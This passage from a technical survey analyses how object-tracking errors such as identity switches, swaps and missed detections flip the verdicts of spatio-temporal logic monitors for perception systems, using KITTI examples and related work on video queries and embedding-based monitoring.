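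### The rule for silent passes and false alarms

Two detections in different frames are linked if they have the same identifier. An identity switch removes links, and a track that covers two objects adds links. Whether such an error makes a formula true or false depends on where the equalities appear in the formula.

An equality is in a positive position if it lies under an even number of negations, and in a negative position if it lies under an odd number. The condition of an implication lies under one extra negation, because φ → ψ is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ. Under STPL's missing-object rule, a formula that uses a live variable in a later frame contains a hidden equality. For example, ◇(P(a) > 0.9) amounts to ◇∃b. (a = b ∧ P(b) > 0.9). One has to write out these hidden equalities before counting negations.

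**Rule.** Suppose the tracker changes only the links between frames and leaves the detections as they are.

- If all equalities between frames are in positive positions, lost links can cause only false alarms, and added links only silent passes.
- If all of them are in negative positions, lost links can cause only silent passes, and added links only false alarms.
- If a formula has both kinds, either error can occur.

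The proof is short. Since the detections are the same, the quantifiers try the same objects, and every comparison of distances, classes or times keeps its value. Only equalities between frames can change, and losing a link turns some of them from true to false. In a positive position, this can make the whole formula false but never true. In a negative position, it can make the formula true but never false. Adding links reverses the argument. ∎

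Formula (4) prohibits something that takes several frames to establish. Its equalities are under a "not", so a broken track can cause a violation to be missed. Formula (5) requires the same object to be seen again, so the same error can make it appear violated when it was satisfied.

### Error types against formula types

The table applies the rule, with some extra reasoning for errors that also change the detections. It needs one more formula, which says that an object keeps its class:

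(6) □∀a@x. □∀b. (a = b → C(b) = C(a))

Each cell shows the wrong verdicts that a single error of that type can cause. "Either" means the error can cause a silent pass or a false alarm, depending on the situation.

| Error | (1) Clear in every frame | (3) Moves away in time | (4) No long stay | (5) Still in view | (6) Keeps its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detections, old ID returns | silent pass | either | silent pass | either | silent pass |
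| False track with its own ID | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
| Identity switch to a new ID | none | false alarm | silent pass | false alarm | silent pass |
| Two objects under one track | none | silent pass | false alarm | silent pass | false alarm |
| Identity swap | none | either | either | none | either |

Formula (2) has the same entries as (6), because it also applies a condition to an object whenever the object is seen again. Fragmentation with a new identifier combines a gap with a switch, so it can cause any error in either of those rows.

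**Missed detections.** Only detections that are present can violate formulas (1), (4) and (6), so missing some cannot cause a violation. Formulas (3) and (5) also need detections to be true. If the detector misses the only sighting beyond 5 metres before the deadline, (3) is wrongly reported as violated. If it misses the whole close approach, (3) holds and no alarm is raised. A one-frame gap at close range makes (5) false, but if a pedestrian comes within 5 metres for a single frame and then disappears, missing that frame makes (5) true.

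**False tracks.** Every formula in the table sets a condition that each identifier must meet on its own, so a false track with its own identifier can add a violation but cannot remove one.

**Identity switches.** If the pedestrian in the opening example moves beyond 5 metres just as the identifier changes, object 1 never appears at a safe distance, and (3) raises a false alarm. Formula (6) still passes if the class changes in the same frame as the identifier. With a tracker that matches only detections of the same class, these changes occur together because the change of class causes the identity switch.

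**A tracker can give two objects the same identifier.** Suppose a pedestrian disappears 4 metres away and the tracker gives their identifier to someone 8 metres away in the next frame. Formulas (3) and (5) are now true, although nobody saw the first pedestrian again. If both people are within 5 metres, their two short stays can count as one long stay, and (4) raises a false alarm.

**Identity swaps.** A swap removes correct links and adds wrong ones. In the four-frame example with pedestrians P and Q, a swap made (3) and (4) true when both should have been false. The opposite happens if P is within 5 metres from 0 to 1.9 seconds and Q from 2.0 to 3.9 seconds, each otherwise in view at 8 metres, and their identifiers swap at 2.0 seconds. Object 1 then seems to stay close for 3.9 seconds, and both formulas raise false alarms. For (6), a swap between a car and a pedestrian causes a false alarm.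 A silent pass requires two real changes of class that cancel out at the moment of the swap, which must be rare.

A swap between two people who are both in view does not affect formula (5), because both identifiers are present before and after the swap. If a switch or a gap splits a stay within 5 metres, (5) is false in the last frame before the break, which shows where (4) may have missed a violation. If a swap splits the stay, both formulas can be true, so (5) may not reveal a violation that (4) missed.

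*PerceMon* has a backward-looking monitor of the same kind as (5). If an object is detected away from the edges of the image with a confidence above 0.8, it must also have been detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. A new identifier in the middle of the image violates this condition, but a swap of identifiers between two objects does not, provided both were detected with enough confidence.

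### Tolerating gaps

A returning identifier does not save formula (4). It requires near(a) in every frame of the stay, so one frame without identifier 1 splits the stay in two. Even a switch that the tracker corrects after three frames can hide a violation. A more tolerant version counts the pedestrian as staying until the same identifier appears at 5 metres or more:

□x. ∀a. (ped(a) → ¬((∀b. (a = b → d(b) < 5)) U (τ − x > 2 ∧ near(a))))

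Suppose the pedestrian in the opening example has identifier 4 only from 1.5 to 1.7 seconds and then has identifier 1 again. The original formula is true, but the tolerant one is false, as it should be. This could matter in practice because many switches are short. Ju and colleagues timed switches on MOT17 with four trackers, and for each tracker at least half lasted no more than 11 frames, though some of those ended because the track ended.

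With this tolerance, someone who walks off behind a van and comes back ten seconds later counts as having stayed. The formula also now has an equality in a positive position, so it can raise a false alarm when the tracker fails to link detections of the same object. For example, if the pedestrian moves 8 metres away under identifier 4 and returns under identifier 1, no detection shows object 1 leaving.

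### Wrong identifiers in the KITTI frames

The six KITTI frames show these effects in published data. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the identifiers by hand, so the example can't be used to estimate how often trackers make mistakes, but it does show how wrong identifiers affect the verdicts on real formulas.

The paper does not give corrected identifiers, so the matches below are inferred from the positions, sizes and classes of the boxes. A number is the identifier printed for that frame, and a dash means no box matches.

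| Object | Frame 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rider, wide box | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Rider, narrow box labelled "pedestrian" | 3 | – | – | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Pedestrian on the right | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | – | – |

Frame 3 also contains a box with identifier 4 and the class "car". It overlaps the pedestrian on the right, and the coordinates don't show whether it contains a car behind the pedestrian or is a second detection of the same pedestrian.

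Between frames 0 and 1, identifier 3 switches from the rider's narrow box to the pedestrian on the right. The left edge of object 3 therefore jumps 355 pixels in 0.04 seconds. The pedestrian moves only 16 pixels, and the pedestrian's boxes in the two frames have an IoU of 0.68.

**An object shifts to the right.** As explained earlier, the formula "eventually, some object shifts to the right in the next frame" is true of these data with or without the jump. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the pedestrian with identifier 3, moving right in frame 1, as their example. They explain that the camera and the pedestrian both moved left, with the camera moving faster. This fits the pedestrian on the right, who had identifier 4 in frame 0, so the example is wrong even though the verdict is correct. Identifier 3 would have been a sound example one frame later, when the left edge of its box moves from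 877 to 911 and both boxes belong to the same pedestrian.

**An object keeps its class.** The paper reports a violation because object 2 changes from cyclist to pedestrian after frame 1. In all, object 2 changes class four times, and the overlaps suggest two different causes:

| Frames | Class of object 2 | IoU with its own previous box | IoU with the better match | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
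| 1 to 2 | cyclist to pedestrian | 0.76 | same box | the detector relabelled the rider |
| 2 to 3 | pedestrian to cyclist | 0.79 | same box | the detector restored the label |
| 3 to 4 | cyclist to pedestrian | 0.43 | 0.82, with object 3 | the identifier moved to the narrow box |
| 4 to 5 | pedestrian to cyclist | 0.49 | 0.84, between object 2 in frame 4 and object 3 in frame 5 | the identifier moved back |

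The formula treats all four as the same fault. Meanwhile it overlooks the 355-pixel jump of identifier 3, because both detections are pedestrians.

The formula "a new object stays" requires a new object to also exist in the next two frames. Object 4 violates it under the printed identifiers, but this is a false alarm because object 4 is the pedestrian on the right, who is visible until frame 3. The narrow box on the rider does vanish after frame 0, and the formula misses this because identifier 3 passes to another person. The verdict is therefore false under both the printed and the correct identifiers, but the printed ones attribute the violation to the wrong object.

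**An object reappears on the side where it left.** If an object moves right, reaches the last quarter of the image and disappears, it may only reappear on the right during the next second. The paper assumes an image 1,100 pixels wide, so the last quarter starts at pixel 825. With the matches above, the pedestrian on the right meets the condition. The left edge of the box moves from 911 to 938 between frames 2 and 3, and the pedestrian is gone in frame 4. With the printed identifiers, object 3 goes from 911 to 541 instead. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent tracking keeps the condition from holding "for viable cases". The formula is vacuously true because its condition never holds. With corrected identifiers, the condition would hold and the formula would still be true, since the pedestrian does not reappear in the remaining two frames.

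The paper reports that only object 2 in frame 0 violates the requirement that confidence does not drop. But object 2's confidence also drops from 0.80 in frame 4 to 0.62 in frame 5, below the limit of 0.72. These two values belong to different boxes. The correct comparison for the narrow box is between 0.80 and 0.68, which is also a violation.

| Requirement | Verdict in the paper | Verdict with matched boxes | Effect of the wrong identifiers |
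|---|---|---|---|
| An object shifts right | true | true | the example is two different objects |
| Objects keep their class | false | false | two of the four changes are not changes of class |
| New objects stay | false | false | accuses the wrong object |
| Objects reappear where they left | true | true | the condition never holds |
| Confidence does not drop | false | false | compares two different boxes |

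None of the five verdicts changes, because each recording gets only one verdict and these frames contain enough real faults, or enough real movement, to determine it regardless of the tracking errors. But an engineer using the results to find which object caused a failure would be misled in several cases. A verdict would change if the recording consisted only of frames 3 to 5. Formula (6) would then be false with the printed identifiers, because object 2 goes from cyclist to pedestrian and back, but true with matched boxes, because every object keeps its class.

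### An implication under "there is"

Some formulas pass silently even without a tracking error, because of how they are written. One is the overlap requirement in *PerceMon*, which, as shown earlier, is true whenever the previous frame contains any other object. This fault matters because the formula should catch identity swaps, which the persistence monitor in the same paper misses.

The formula ∃b. (a = b → ψ) is false in only two situations. Either the frame is empty, or its only object is a itself and ψ fails. For the overlap requirement, this has odd consequences:

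| Previous frame | As printed, with ∃b and "implies" | Corrected, with ∀b and "implies" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | false | true |
| Only the same ID, boxes overlap enough | true | true |
| Only the same ID, boxes do not overlap enough | false | false |
| The same ID, not enough overlap, and other objects | **true** | false |
| Only other IDs | true | true |

As printed, the formula flags a pedestrian who appears on an empty road but ignores a tracker that throws an identifier across a crowded one. The corrected form is

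∀a@x. ●w ∀b@y. (a = b → overlap),

where ●w is the weak "previous", which is true in the first frame.

The preprint and the version that Balakrishnan and colleagues published in 2021 contain the same formula, so the error isn't confined to an early draft. Their persistence formula, on the same page, correctly puts "and" after "there is". They ran both monitors in simulated traffic with an average of 2, 5 and 10 objects, but the paper reports computing times rather than verdicts, so the fault doesn't invalidate its results. Their English sentence makes the intended meaning clear, but it's unclear whether the tool received the intended version, and its README has build instructions but no formulas. A two-frame recording shows which version any installed copy uses. In the first frame, object 1 is on the left and object 2 is on the right, and in the second their identifiers are exchanged. At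 the second frame, the printed formula is true and the corrected one is false.

Every frame in the KITTI data has at least two detections, so the printed formula is true from frame 1 onwards, regardless of the boxes. The corrected formula detects some of the wrong identifiers. *PerceMon* measures the required 30 percent against the area of the current box.

| Change | Share of the current box that overlaps | As printed | Corrected |
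|---|---|---|---|
| ID 3, frames 0 to 1 | 0% | true | false |
| ID 3, frames 2 to 3 | 0% | true | false |
| ID 2, frames 3 to 4 | 100% | true | true |
| ID 2, frames 4 to 5 | 49% | true | true |

The corrected formula detects both jumps across the image but misses both changes on the rider, because one box lies inside the other and their overlap remains large. An overlap test can therefore miss an identity error between objects that are very close together, which is when trackers tend to confuse them.

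The same fault appears in a template from the STPL paper. When Hekmatnejad and colleagues discuss what to do without reliable identifiers, they first show the general form of a requirement that relies on them:

□∀a. ◇∃b. (a = b → φ)

This is even weaker than the overlap formula, because "eventually" includes the current frame and all later ones. It is false only if, from some frame on, the recording contains no object other than a, and φ never holds for a. In the KITTI recording the template is true for every φ, even a contradiction. The proposed replacement, which matches objects by overlap and class, also puts "implies" under "there is" and has the same defect.

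There are two plausible corrections:

- □∀a. ◇∃b. (a = b ∧ φ), if the same object must satisfy φ at some point.
- □∀a. □∀b. (a = b → φ), if it must satisfy φ whenever it is in view.

The fault does not affect the verdicts discussed above, because the paper's numbered requirements do not copy the template. Where they compare identifiers, they use "and" after "there is" and "implies" after "for every". A new requirement based on the template would have the fault.

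One can test for this kind of mistake by replacing the condition on the re-identified object with a contradiction and running the monitor on a recording in which objects persist. If the formula is still true, it is not checking those objects.

### How often verdicts change

No published work seems to measure how often tracking errors flip the verdict of a formula in STPL or a related logic. The table of errors lists which wrong verdicts are possible, and scores such as IDF1 measure how often identifiers are wrong, but neither gives that rate. In the opening example, a switch at 0.5 seconds would leave the verdict on (4) unchanged, while one at 1.5 seconds reverses it, though both count as one switch.

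The closest measurement of how tracking errors affect safety decisions deliberately excludes identity errors. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, placed simulated stationary robots in real videos of pedestrians. A robot should stop whenever a pedestrian is less than half a metre away, which is a frame-local requirement. The experiment used the videos' annotations to match detections to pedestrians, so a tracker could not confuse two people.

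Even so, the robots often failed to stop. The detector found 43 percent of the annotated pedestrians in one scene and 26 percent in another. With the most accurate method for locating pedestrians and a rule based on distance along the ground, the system missed 56.7 percent of the dangerous moments in the first scene and 77.5 percent in the second. Taiwo and Ekechi identify missed detections as the largest cause. This agrees with the first column of the error table, where a missed detection causes silent passes and an identity error has no effect. The detector did poorly on video from raised cameras, which were used in both scenes, so the rates don't apply to a camera on a vehicle.

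Research on video search comes closer to addressing identity errors. A search query is also a formula, and it is true when a video segment matches. If the verdict is false, the program skips the segment, so an error that would raise an alarm in a safety monitor goes unnoticed in a search. *Evaluating Temporal Queries Over Video Feeds* (Chen and Yu, 2020) gives the example of finding segments in which the same two red cars and the same two people appear together for five minutes. All four identity links are in positive positions, so a single broken track can make the search miss the segment. If each track independently had a 90 percent chance of lasting the five minutes, all four would last in about 66 percent of cases.

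*MavVStream* (2022), a system for querying video, separates errors in evaluating a query from errors in the data. For two of its queries, the answers were 100 percent accurate against the data extracted from the video but less accurate against the video itself, partly because the extraction program had mistakenly given detections the same object identifier. A third query depended on a threshold for deciding whether two images showed the same object. In one video, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.799 reduced the accuracy from its best value to zero.

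Chao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Track Merging for Effective Video Query Processing*, counted how often one object has two tracks. They ran the tracker Tracktor on MOT17 and compared pairs of tracks in windows of up to 2,000 frames. An average window had 400 pairs, and in 8 of them both tracks belonged to the same object. Broken links like these cause silent passes in (4) and false alarms in (3) and (5).

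Chao and colleagues address this by finding such pairs and merging them before any query runs. The basic method measures how different the boxes in two tracks look, averages over all pairs of boxes, and keeps the most similar pairs of tracks. Keeping about 5 percent of the pairs is enough to include 95 percent of those that belong together. In an average window, that gives 20 candidates, of which seven or eight are correct. Merging all 20 automatically would join about twelve pairs of tracks that belong to different objects. By the rule above, this would replace silent passes in (4) with false alarms, and false alarms in (3) and (5) with silent passes. Chao and colleagues allow for a person to inspect the candidates first, which avoids the problem for recordings but not for a monitor in a moving vehicle.

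Existing techniques would be enough to measure directly how tracking errors change verdicts. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) already makes the necessary comparison, though for formulas about embeddings rather than tracked identifiers. It writes each requirement twice, once for the true state of the world and once for the monitor's input, and counts how often the two verdicts agree.

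To separate identity errors from detection errors, one could adapt the method that Taiwo and Ekechi use to divide blame between the stopping rule and the perception system. Let E(D, I) be the share of wrong verdicts with detections D and identifiers I, each either annotated (A) or produced by the perception system (P). Since E(A, A) is zero, the part due to identity is

½ [E(A, P) + E(P, P) − E(P, A)].

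This averages the effect of switching to the tracker's identifiers with perfect detections and the effect with real ones. Computing it requires four runs of the monitor on an annotated dataset such as MOT17: one for each of the three terms, and one with annotated detections and identifiers to supply the correct verdicts. An evaluation should report the result separately for each formula, and for silent passes and false alarms, because an average over (4) and (5) would combine errors in opposite directions.

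## Writing requirements without tracker identifiers

When a wrong identifier can change a verdict, an engineer can write the requirement without identifiers. Frame-local formulas already avoid them, but a requirement about behaviour over time usually needs another way to connect earlier detections with later ones, such as the position of the box. The engineer can also keep the identifiers and add formulas that test them.

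### Overlapping boxes

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a substitute for a = b. Two detections count as the same object if they have the same class and their boxes overlap. For requirement (5), that a close pedestrian must still be in view in the next frame, this gives

(7) □∀a@x. ((ped(a) ∧ d(a) < 5) → ○w ∃b. (ped(b) ∧ σ(a) ⊓ σ(b) ≠ ∅))

Formula (7) never compares identifiers, so an identity switch cannot affect it. In the KITTI frames, the substitute links the pedestrian on the right in frame 0 to the same pedestrian in frame 1, although the printed identifier, 4, is missing from frame 1.

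Formula (7) differs from the printed template, which has the misplaced implication discussed in the previous section. The template also tests C(a) = C(b) with a snapshot a, and under STPL's missing-object rule that comparison is false if a's old identifier is absent from the later frame. The template would then fail after an identity switch, the case it is meant to handle. Formula (7) avoids this by checking each object's class in its own frame, and the missing-object rule does not apply to a snapshot's box.

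The third difference is the time between the two boxes. The paper's text describes objects that overlap the original "in the previous frame", but the template uses "eventually", so it compares the original box with boxes in all later frames. In the KITTI recording, the pedestrian on the right moves so fast across the image that after 0.12 seconds the old and new boxes share only a strip 16 pixels wide.

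### How fast an object may move

Hekmatnejad and colleagues say that the substitute needs a sufficient sampling rate, and a short calculation shows what is sufficient. Suppose a box of length L moves lengthwise at speed v, and frames are δ seconds apart. The old box extends from 0 to L and the new one from vδ to vδ + L. They overlap if

vδ < L,

so the object must move less than its own length between frames. The frame rate must therefore be higher than v/L. The table applies this to boxes seen from above, with positions measured relative to the vehicle.

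| Object | Length | Relative speed | Frames per second | Movement per frame | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.5 m | 15 m/s | 10 | 1.5 m | 67% |
| Car | 4.5 m | 15 m/s | 2 | 7.5 m | none |
| Pedestrian, vehicle stopped | 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 10 | 0.15 m | 70% |
| Pedestrian, vehicle moving | 0.5 m | 15 m/s | 10 | 1.5 m | none |

The car needs at least 3.4 frames per second, but the pedestrian approached at 15 m/s needs more than 30. Most of that relative speed comes from the vehicle's own motion, so converting the boxes to fixed ground coordinates first helps. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s then needs just over 3 frames per second.

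STPL formulas can test the frame rate by checking that each object's box overlaps its own earlier box, but they rely on identifiers to match the object to that earlier box. They are safest on annotated recordings, where identifiers are more reliable than a tracker's.

Requirements that span more time are harder to convert. A car moving at 15 m/s leaves its original box after 0.3 seconds, so (3) would have to match boxes from each frame to the next. Its deadline is 3 seconds, which at 10 frames per second takes a chain of 30 nested quantifiers, because STPL has no operator that repeats the step. In a crowd, the chain could also switch from one person to another.

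### Two pedestrians side by side

Suppose pedestrians P and Q walk side by side across the image. Their boxes are 90 pixels wide and equally high, with left edges at pixels 0 and 60. Both boxes move 16 pixels to the right by the next frame. The table shows how much of each new box the old boxes cover.

| | New box of P | New box of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old box of P | 82% | 16% |
| Old box of Q | 51% | 82% |

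All four pairs overlap, so the substitute treats P and Q as the same object. If the detector misses P in the second frame, Q's box still satisfies (7) for P, and the monitor reports no problem.

If the frame rate is high enough and class labels are steady, the substitute keeps all the correct links and adds some wrong ones. By the rule from the previous section, the added links can cause only silent passes in positive positions, as in (7), and only false alarms in negative positions, as in "for every ... if", because there Q's behaviour also counts against P. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call the substitute's results "more conservative", but for a safety monitor this is true only in negative positions.

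Raising the required overlap to 60 percent would remove both wrong matches in the table, but an object could then move only 40 percent of its length between frames, and the car would need 8.4 frames per second instead of 3.4. The formula could instead accept only the new box with the largest overlap. This works here as long as P and Q move less than 30 pixels per frame, which is half the distance between them. Beyond that, P's new box covers more of Q's old box than Q's new box does. A formula that selects the largest overlap is already a simple tracker, but it lacks the one-to-one assignment that SORT would enforce.

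The class condition causes a separate problem for (6), which says that an object keeps its class. If detections match only when their classes agree, no recording can violate (6). Without the condition, neighbours of different classes cause false alarms. In the KITTI recording, for example, the pedestrian on the right in frame 2 overlaps a box labelled "car" in frame 3.

### Formulas that test the tracker

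Instead of replacing identifiers, a formula can check them against the boxes. The corrected overlap requirement from *PerceMon* is such a check, since it requires the same identifier to stay in roughly the same place. As shown earlier, it misses the two identity errors on the rider in the KITTI frames. The converse requirement is that a pedestrian in the same place must have the same identifier:

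(8) □∀a@x. (ped(a) → ○w ∀b. ((ped(b) ∧ Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) > 0.5 × Area(σ(b))) → a = b))

Evaluated by hand on the six frames, (8) is violated by five pairs of detections:

| Frames | Old and new ID | Share of new box covered | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4, 3 | 81% | the pedestrian on the right changes ID |
| 2 to 3 | 3, 5 | 100% | the pedestrian on the right changes ID |
| 2 to 3 | 2, 3 | 100% | false alarm: the rider's wide box, labelled "pedestrian", covers the narrow one |
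| 3 to 4 | 3, 2 | 90% | the rider's narrow box changes ID |
| 4 to 5 | 2, 3 | 84% | the rider's narrow box changes ID |

Formula (8) finds all four identity errors between consecutive pedestrian boxes, including the two on the rider, and raises one false alarm. It would raise many more in a crowd where boxes cover each other by more than half. If the frame rate is so low that objects no longer overlap their old boxes, the *PerceMon* requirement raises an alarm even when the identifiers are correct, while (8) is vacuously true.

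Neither check explains why an identifier disappears. An object can leave the image at the border or pass behind something else, but it should not vanish from the middle of an open road. The occlusion formula of Hekmatnejad and colleagues, described earlier, requires that any object that vanishes away from the image borders be hidden by another object. It treats the object as hidden if its box in the current frame overlaps the other object's box in either the current frame or the next.

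The formula found inconsistent occlusion labels in 17 KITTI recordings. In one of them, recording 0008, which has 390 images, it flagged frames 11, 15 and 261 in less than 2 seconds. Each of these frames has a car labelled "largely occluded" that was labelled "partly occluded" one frame earlier. Hekmatnejad and colleagues judged the new labels inconsistent with the other occlusion labels.

The experiment shows that a formula can find mistakes in a widely used dataset without a second set of annotations. It does not measure how well the formula detects identity errors, because the mistakes were in the occlusion labels. In a tracker's output, an identity switch would count as a disappearance, and the formula would flag it if the pedestrian were alone. If the pedestrian were next to another person, that person's box would count as a hiding place, and the formula would not flag the switch. Trackers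 make many of their switches when pedestrians are close together.

A similar formula checks where objects come from. A car approaching on the drivable area ahead must also have existed in the previous frame, farther away. Two consecutive frames from nuScenes violate this requirement because the annotations for the earlier frame omit the car, which no laser points had hit. A new identifier for a car already in view would also violate the requirement, so an engineer would still have to look at the images to find the cause.

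### How often such checks are right

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, measured how often checks of this kind find real errors. A model assertion is a short program that examines a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score when something looks wrong. For checks over time, the user supplies a list of attributes that should stay the same, a minimum duration T, and a function that assigns an identifier to each output. The software then reports attributes that change and objects that appear or disappear for less than T.

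The researchers drew 50 random cases flagged by each assertion and inspected them by hand. Two of the assertions for detected vehicles use identifiers and two do not:

| Assertion | What it flags | Uses identifiers? | Detector was wrong | Detector or identifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | an object vanishes briefly | yes | 96% | 100% |
| Appear | an object appears briefly | yes | 88% | 100% |
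| Multibox | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | no | 100% | – |
| Agree | camera and laser scanner disagree | no | 98% | – |

Every flicker and appear alarm in the sample pointed to a real error, but for 2 of the 50 flicker alarms and 6 of the 50 appear alarms, the error was in the identifier rather than the detector. An alarm from such a check is therefore good evidence of an error, though not always one in the detector. The figures do not measure how many errors the assertions missed.

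Some of the errors were in detections with confidence as high as the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a confidence threshold would not have caught them. Kang and colleagues did not use flicker on nuScenes because its frame rate, 2 frames per second, was too low. The overlap test for the car in the earlier calculation also fails at that rate.

### Patterns over frames

The same choice about identifiers arises in search tools as in monitors. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) describes a language for searching sequences of frames the way ordinary regular expressions search text. Each position in a Spatial Regular Expression (SpRE) is a condition on a whole frame, such as "a pedestrian's box overlaps a car's box". The user can put these conditions in sequence, give alternatives or repeat them.

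The search program, STREM, treats each distinct condition as one symbol and, like text search, builds an automaton, which is a set of states connected by transitions. One frame can satisfy several conditions at once, so STREM may have to follow several states in parallel. It reads recorded data forwards, but on live data it starts at the newest frame and reads backwards. A limit on the length of the pattern keeps this backward search short.

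The language first appeared in 2023, and the 2024 version added arithmetic on distances and areas. In the 2024 version, a variable can hold an object while a condition tests several things about it, such as whether the same cyclist is in front of the vehicle and less than a metre away. The variable lasts for a single frame, and neither version can track an object from one frame to the next.

Anderson and colleagues therefore word their queries carefully. One finds *some* pedestrian hidden by a car, then *some* pedestrian in the open, then *some* pedestrian hidden again. This query had 336 matches in Woven Planet Perception, a collection of driving recordings, but a match need not show one person walking between two cars. Another query matches when some cyclist is within a metre of the vehicle's front left side for 300 frames (five seconds in their simulator), even if the cyclist is not the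 same one throughout.

The 2023 and 2024 papers both report finding more than 20,000 matches in under 296 milliseconds. The 2024 speed tests ran on an ordinary laptop processor with up to 150,000 frames. The data already contained labelled objects, so the time doesn't include detecting them.

Counting frames measures duration correctly only if the frame rate is constant. *Timed Perception Pattern Matching using Spatial Timed Automata* (Yu and Waga) adds clocks, so a pattern can specify a pedestrian within 3 metres for at least half a second. The spatial condition still applies to one frame at a time.

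For some safety requirements, "someone" is a useful substitute for "the same person". Formula (4) says that no pedestrian stays within 5 metres for more than 2 seconds. Let close be short for ∃a. (ped(a) ∧ d(a) < 5). A frame-local alternative is

(9) □x. ¬(close U (τ − x > 2 ∧ close)),

which says that the space around the vehicle is never occupied by pedestrians for more than 2 seconds without a break. If one pedestrian stays too long, (9) is false whatever the tracker does, provided the detector sees and correctly labels a close pedestrian in every frame. The price is false alarms at a busy crossing, where ten people may each pass in 1.5 seconds with no gap between them. At 10 frames per second, a SpRE can search for violations of (9) by looking for 22 consecutive frames with a close pedestrian.

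Formula (3), which requires each close pedestrian to be seen farther away within 3 seconds, also has a stricter frame-local version. Whenever a pedestrian is close, there must be a frame within 3 seconds in which no pedestrian is closer than 5 metres. With correct detections, this guarantees that each person has moved away or gone out of view. It does not guarantee that they were seen at a safe distance, and it fails whenever newcomers keep the area occupied. Replacing "that pedestrian" with "some pedestrian" in (3) would be much worse, because a bystander 20 metres away would then satisfy the formula for everyone.

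*Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (2026) extends SpREs to reintroduce object identity, and presents three example queries as inexpressible in the original language. Two require the same pedestrian to appear in five frames, in one case overlapping a car or bus each time, and these do need identifiers. The third requires three frames in which every car is more than 500 units from every pedestrian. This condition is frame-local, and the 2024 grammar can already express it by negating the statement that some car and some pedestrian are within 500 units of each other.

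The paper also describes a small language model trained to answer such queries from object labels. The model's answers were exactly right for 82 percent of queries about a sequence of events, but for only 53 percent of queries about the same object or all objects over time.

### Comparing whole images

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* introduced Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) in May 2026. Its conditions apply to an embedding of the whole camera image, computed by a neural network, rather than to detected objects. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot's gripper holding a block, and the network turns these into target embeddings. A basic condition is true if the current embedding is within a distance ε of at least one target embedding. "Not", "and" and "until" combine these conditions as in other temporal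 logics.

The value of ε determines which images count as similar enough. One method uses labelled recordings to find the value with the best F1 score, which balances missed events against false detections. The other gives a statistical guarantee. For each of n labelled recordings, it finds the largest distance at which the situation was present. It sets ε to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these distances, where α is the accepted risk. With 40 recordings and α = 0.1, this is the 37th smallest. If a new recording comes from the same kind of data, the condition will detect every moment in it when the situation is present, with at least 90 percent probability.

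The experiments compared ETL's verdicts with verdicts based on the true state or, for real robots, on the position of the gripper:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated car, reaching a goal | F1 0.85 |
| Simulated car, entering a forbidden area | F1 0.80 |
| Simulated car, two goals in order | correct in all test runs |
| Simulated robot arm, stacking blocks | F1 0.897 |
| Simulated robot arm, sorting blocks by colour | F1 0.593 |
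| Simulated robot arm, picking up and placing an object | F1 0.961 |
| Real robot arms, five recordings | mean F1 0.813, order correct in 4 of 5 |

The guarantee applies to whole recordings rather than individual frames. The second threshold raised the share of true frames detected from 83 to 93 percent for reaching the goal, but lowered it from 94 to 92 percent for the forbidden area.

On the real recordings, Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, had a mean F1 of only 0.390. The version tested was from 2024 and had 2 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. Qwen2-VL did score higher than ETL on the longest task, a chain of four steps. ETL made one mistake about order, in a recording whose phases looked alike.

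ETL describes the whole scene with one embedding, so identity switches cannot affect it, but a formula also cannot express "every pedestrian", count the people in the scene or specify which of them moved away. An engineer could collect reference images of someone standing close to a vehicle and forbid similar scenes from lasting more than 2 seconds. This requirement would resemble (9), with a threshold on visual similarity instead of the 5-metre distance. None of the experiments involved pedestrians or traffic, so it is unknown how reliably such a threshold would distinguish 4 metres from 6.

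## Formal semantics for objects that appear, vanish, merge and split

In STPL, a variable keeps its reference from frame to frame by keeping an identifier. Logicians were asking what makes a variable refer to the same thing in two states long before anyone applied temporal logic to video. Gadducci and Trotta (2021), in *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics*, illustrate the problem with a system that alternates between two states, only one of which contains an item i. The same item may return each time, or the system may make a new item and reuse the name, and the states alone don't show which. The same doubt applies to identifier 4 in the KITTI frames, which returns in frame 3 after a two-frame gap.

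### Fixed and growing domains

The domain of a state is the set of things its quantifiers range over. The simplest approach is to use one domain for all states, so that a variable refers to the same element throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* calls this eternalist quantification. In presentist quantification, each moment has its own domain.

With a single domain, "for every x, always φ(x)" implies "always, for every x, φ(x)". The proof in *Supplement to Temporal Logic* (Goranko and Rumberg, 2020) relies on the principle that whatever is true now will always have been true. Suppose "for every x, always φ(x)" is true now. At any later moment, this statement will have been true, so φ holds at that moment for everything that was in the domain before. Because the domain has not changed, φ holds for everything in it. The last step fails if a child runs into view,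 so formula (2), which covers only the pedestrians in the first frame, can be true when (1) is false.

A fixed domain also rules out merging and splitting, because each element keeps its identity and so can't combine with another or divide in two. Gadducci, Laretto and Trotta (2023), in *Specification and verification of a linear-time temporal logic for graph transformation*, make this point about copying an item.

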